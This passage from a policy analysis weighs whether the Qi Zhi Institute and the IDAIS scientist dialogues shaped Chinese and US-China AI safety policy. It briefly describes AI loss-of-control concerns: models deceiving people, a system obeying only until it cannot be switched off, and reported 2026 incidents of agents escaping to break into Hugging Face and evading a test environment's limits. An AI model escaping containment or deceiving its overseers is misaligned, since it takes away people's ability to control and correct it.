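BAAI is not on the Shanghai list, but that does not show that it stayed away from the meeting, since Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory attended and is not on the list either. Nor does the list show whether BAAI's absence from it had anything to do with the United States adding BAAI to its Entity List four months earlier.

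Sources also give Yao different titles. The conference guest profiles in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Who they are* (2025) list him as dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, while Tsinghua University's report on the London meeting lists only his two Tsinghua deanships.

### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The participants turned their attention from AI systems that escape human control to people who misuse AI. They argued that AI enables more people to cause harm and increases the harm they can cause.

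Their most urgent warning, for the year to April 2027, was that non-state groups would soon gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities. According to the text published by Tsinghua AIR, frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The signatories feared attacks on hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets and air traffic control. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could prevent damage on the scale of a whole society.

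Much of their plan depends on developers giving verified defenders early access to powerful models, so that the defenders can repair weaknesses before the wider release. After that release, developers would check users' identities and watch for misuse. The signatories considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall them once released. They also wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and to share information about threats.

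For biology, they proposed removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, though they conceded that this would only slow its spread. They also suggested tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Authorities would get early access to high-risk systems so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

Non-state attackers are a convenient subject for Chinese and American scientists because both governments have reason to fear them and neither would have to give up its own cyber weapons to act against them. The two versions of the statement define these attackers slightly differently. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking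 group working for a state would fall outside the Chinese definition but could fall within the English one. Governments would have to settle that difference to turn the statement into an agreement.

### Cooperation outside the dialogues

Yao also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Western scientists including Bengio and Hinton. The journal Science published it in May 2024. All four IDAIS conveners were among its 25 authors, as were Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a Chinese governance scholar who later signed the Shanghai statement.

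The paper put safety research at only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, much as the Oxford signatories had. It also called for rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, an idea that reappeared in London as thresholds for testing and delay. The overlap in people and proposals suggests that the paper and the dialogues came from the same network of scientists, which Yao had joined well before the institute became a partner.

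SAIF also works with other institutions in China. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that BAAI was its partner for the Beijing meeting. In March 2026, a month before London, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a joint safety seminar with Yao, who was again the host, and other researchers.

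## How outside analysts judge the institute's influence on Track 2 diplomacy

Track 2 talks can influence a government to different degrees. At the least, officials meet the scientists and hear their case. Officials may go further and adopt the scientists' language or set up the kind of institution they proposed. The greatest influence is on conduct, as when a regulator changes its rules or a company holds back a model it would otherwise have released.

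The claim that the Qi Zhi Institute influenced Chinese policy through the dialogues rests on four premises:

1. The scientists reached senior officials.
2. Official language and institutions later resembled the scientists' statements.
3. The dialogues helped to cause that resemblance.
4. The institute made a difference beyond what Yao, Tsinghua and SAIF would have achieved without it.

The evidence gets weaker going down the list, and the analysts barely discuss the last premise.

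### The analysts' verdicts

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They credited CnAISDA's creation to a small group of policy entrepreneurs, among them Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, and called it a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks. They also thought a speech by Xi suggested that the group "may be influencing" China's leaders.

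They were less sure that the leaders shared the group's fears. In their summary, they write that state support for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily" from a wish to take part in global affairs. Their introduction is more cautious, suggesting only that this wish may explain much of the support. A government with that motive could back safety talks in order to be included in them, without restricting its own developers.

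Singer and colleagues call Yao one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, which would eliminate them if they did nothing. But Singer and colleagues do not credit him alone with any policy.

The same three authors were less positive about CnAISDA by October 2025, when they wrote for AI Frontiers. In June they had proposed the coming World AI Conference as a test of its influence, based on whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang used the conference to back a new World AI Cooperation Organization, but the authors saw China's diplomacy focusing increasingly on spreading the technology. They found the companies' renewed safety promises slightly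 stronger on frontier risks, whereas Concordia AI found the wording vaguer. The authors also noted that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar international promises in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. They concluded that CnAISDA had so far taken "little substantive action" on risks of global scale.

Two of the three had already surveyed the field for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, looked for Chinese organisations that did similar work to the British and American safety institutes. They searched English-language reports, the Chinese web and Chinese government documents, then picked out five organisations as the most promising for foreign institutes to approach:

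- CAICT, for testing models
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for research, testing and international cooperation
- TC260, for standards
- Tsinghua's I-AIIG, for international cooperation
- BAAI, also for international cooperation

The five are a shortlist, not ranked by merit. The paper does not mention the Qi Zhi Institute. Yao appears only in the references and in a footnote that describes him as a convener of IDAIS and a member of I-AIIG's academic committee.

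Elmgren and Guest may have omitted the institute because they left out most academic groups, and it works closely with universities. But they covered state-backed labs, including one in Shenzhen whose military links made it a poor partner, and even a Shanghai safety laboratory that was only three months old. They would probably have mentioned a Shanghai lab with much visible safety work. Timing matters more, since the survey came out four months before the Paris launch and nine months before the Shanghai dialogue. BAAI had been the Chinese partner for IDAIS until then, and Elmgren and Guest credited it for that. The omission suggests that the institute had a low profile in AI safety in 2024, but it doesn't show how much influence the institute has had since.

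The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, takes a more hopeful view of China. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and experts that show a willingness to cooperate, including Yao's warning in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI does not examine why officials spoke as they did. Because it chose the statements for their promise, the collection is a poor guide to how common such views are in Beijing.

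| Assessment | Main verdict | Whom it concerns | Mention of the Qi Zhi Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Guest, October 2024 | Five promising partners for foreign safety institutes | Five other organisations | None |
| Singer and colleagues, June 2025 | A few experts won China a safety body, but the state's motives were probably mostly diplomatic | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and their allies | Co-host of the Paris launch |
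| AI Frontiers, October 2025 | Eminent people, few resources and little action | CnAISDA as a whole | None |
| MIRI, July 2026 | China is willing to cooperate | The government and prominent experts, including Yao | None |

Elmgren and Guest contributed to three of these four assessments, and MIRI relies on the Carnegie paper for its account of CnAISDA's leaders, so the assessments are not independent. If that small team overrated the policy entrepreneurs, the other assessments would do little to correct the mistake.

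### Access to officials

The scientists reached senior officials. The participants in Beijing presented their statement to officials in 2024, and Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, during the Shanghai dialogue. Singer and colleagues explain that such contacts may matter more in China than elsewhere because academics there are often the main channel by which policy ideas reach the party's leaders, and many advise those leaders directly.

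But China's leaders could also hear about these dangers without foreign dialogue. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, spoke to the Politburo about the "healthy development" of AI in 2018, five years before the first IDAIS meeting. Reports give few details of the talk. In 2021 Gao co-wrote what Elmgren and Guest consider one of the most detailed Chinese academic papers on how very capable AI might escape human control. The paper covers the difficulty of giving such a system the right goal, and the danger that it might obey people only until they could no longer switch it off. Gao later published recommendations in a party newspaper on keeping humans in control.

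### Where the official language came from

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". According to MIRI, he also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. These concerns are close to those of the IDAIS scientists.

The difficulty is that most of these ideas were in official use before the dialogues could have put them there:

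| Date | Official statement or document | Dialogues already held |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from an advisory body to the science ministry say AI must always remain under human control | None |
| July 2023 | China's UN ambassador calls for risk warning and response, and for people to be able to "press the stop button" | None |
| February 2024 | A TC260 standard asks companies to consider deception, self-replication and self-improvement | Oxford |
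| September 2024 | A safety framework describes AI copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control | Oxford and Beijing; Venice the same month |
| April 2025 | A Politburo study session calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | Oxford, Beijing and Venice |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | All five |

Xi's 2026 list of measures nearly repeats the Politburo's list from fifteen months earlier. The Politburo session took place three months before the Shanghai dialogue, the only dialogue in which the Qi Zhi Institute was a partner. That dialogue therefore cannot be the origin of the list, though it may have helped to keep attention on the subject. The Paris launch of CnAISDA is a more plausible origin, because it came two months before the session and its founding document called for early warning. However, the ambassador had already asked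 for warning systems in 2023.

The TC260 standard similarly makes it hard to credit the Beijing dialogue with influence. A month before the scientists drew their red lines there, the standard had listed nearly the same dangers, including help with chemical and biological weapons, though it set no tests for them. Elmgren and Guest add that when officials began turning it into a more authoritative national standard in May, the first draft left these long-term risks out. Any influence the Beijing dialogue had on the standards committee that spring was not visible in the draft.

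The September 2024 framework fits the case for influence better. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes it as the first to include an explicit scenario of future loss of control. The framework came six months after the Beijing dialogue and covered several of the same dangers. A revised version a year later added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. The dialogues could have encouraged this, but so could the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where China signed a declaration on the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI.

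English translations can also make the two sides sound closer than they are. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Elmgren and Guest point out that Party calls for "controllable" AI have historically meant that the state should control the technology. The 2024 framework is clearly about people losing control of AI, but a shorter slogan may not be.

Foreign examples influenced institutions as well as language. Singer and colleagues trace the testing, research and standard setting in CnAISDA's launch document to the functions Britain gave its own institute in 2023. Yao and others argued for a Chinese counterpart, and their lobbying may well have brought it about sooner. But its design came more from other governments' institutes than from an IDAIS statement.

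Better evidence that a dialogue influenced official policy would be an official document that cites the dialogue, a distinctive phrase in the document that first appeared in the dialogue's statement, or an account from someone who helped draft both texts. Zhou Bowen is one promising link, because he attended the Shanghai dialogue and became chair of the TC260 working group on AI safety eight months later. But Zhou was already calling for safety to keep pace with capability in July 2024, and he directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, not the Qi Zhi Institute.

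### Changes in conduct

China's clearest recent policy change concerns AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to users, according to The Straits Times. In August a foreign ministry official said China was also speeding up research into a broader AI law.

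These steps go beyond speeches, but agents had also become a practical concern by then. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British test environment. Such incidents would give a regulator reason to act even without any statement from scientists. They may explain the later interest in a law, but they came too late to explain the May guidelines.

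China also has an earlier precedent for testing before release, one of the scientists' main demands. Since 2023, companies have had to submit generative AI services to the cyberspace regulator for review before offering them to the public. The reviews focus mostly on politically sensitive content, but Beijing could extend them to dangerous abilities without building a new system. If it did so soon after a dialogue, that would be much better evidence of influence than another speech.

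The dialogues seem to have had little effect so far on Chinese practice with open-weight models. The London signatories considered delays especially important for such models. Fu Ying had argued for openness in February 2025, replying to Bengio that it makes problems easier to detect, though she accepted that open models may be easier to misuse. Chinese developers now promote open models partly as tools for cyber defence. Because these models are one of China's commercial strengths, this is the scientists' most costly advice to follow.

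### The American and Chinese government talks

The talks between the Chinese and US governments in autumn 2026 come closest so far to what participants in the Track 2 dialogues have asked for. In September, officials discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up the channel later that month. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

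On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what he expected from the next round: the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Only seven months earlier, the London signatories had asked for testing before release and the sharing of information about threats.

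A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So when Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" that month, he probably meant something narrower than the binding compact that the London signatories wanted.

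There are at least three other explanations for the talks:

- **Trade and summits.** Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials were already negotiating over trade. AI was an obvious addition to the agenda. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.
- **Fear of the other side's models.** On 13 September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. An alert channel would appeal to a government with that worry.
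- **Other Track 2 talks.** Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had held ten rounds of talks on AI and national security by mid-2024. The participants discussed AI in weapons and in the control of nuclear arms, and identified subjects for the two governments to take up.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Brookings talks look especially relevant to this agreement. Human involvement in military decisions is not among the main demands of the IDAIS statements. The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden said that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

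Several dialogues covered overlapping subjects with some of the same Chinese experts, so even proof that Track 2 talks had shaped the agreements would not show which talks had done so. Shaping the agreements also meant influencing Washington, and although a Chinese institute might help to persuade Beijing, it seems unlikely to persuade the Trump administration.

### The institute's own share

The analysts' main evidence of the Qi Zhi Institute's own influence is the Paris launch, which Tsinghua could probably have run alone. Yao's invitation to Hinton is also evidence of access in Shanghai, but the city government had its own reasons to welcome famous guests before its conference.

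The institute may have been more useful as a convenient partner. Once the American Entity List had made BAAI an awkward host, the Shanghai AI Laboratory was the natural choice, but it had politically sensitive ties to SenseTime, which the United States has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, was the laboratory's director until late 2023, and Elmgren and Guest found some overlap in staff between the two organisations. A small institute under a Turing Award winner would have been an easier partner for SAIF to be publicly associated with.

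This is only a guess about SAIF's reasons, and SAIF worked with the laboratory anyway. If it is right, the institute made it easier to hold a dialogue in China at an awkward time. That would be a real contribution to access, but far short of changing Chinese policy.
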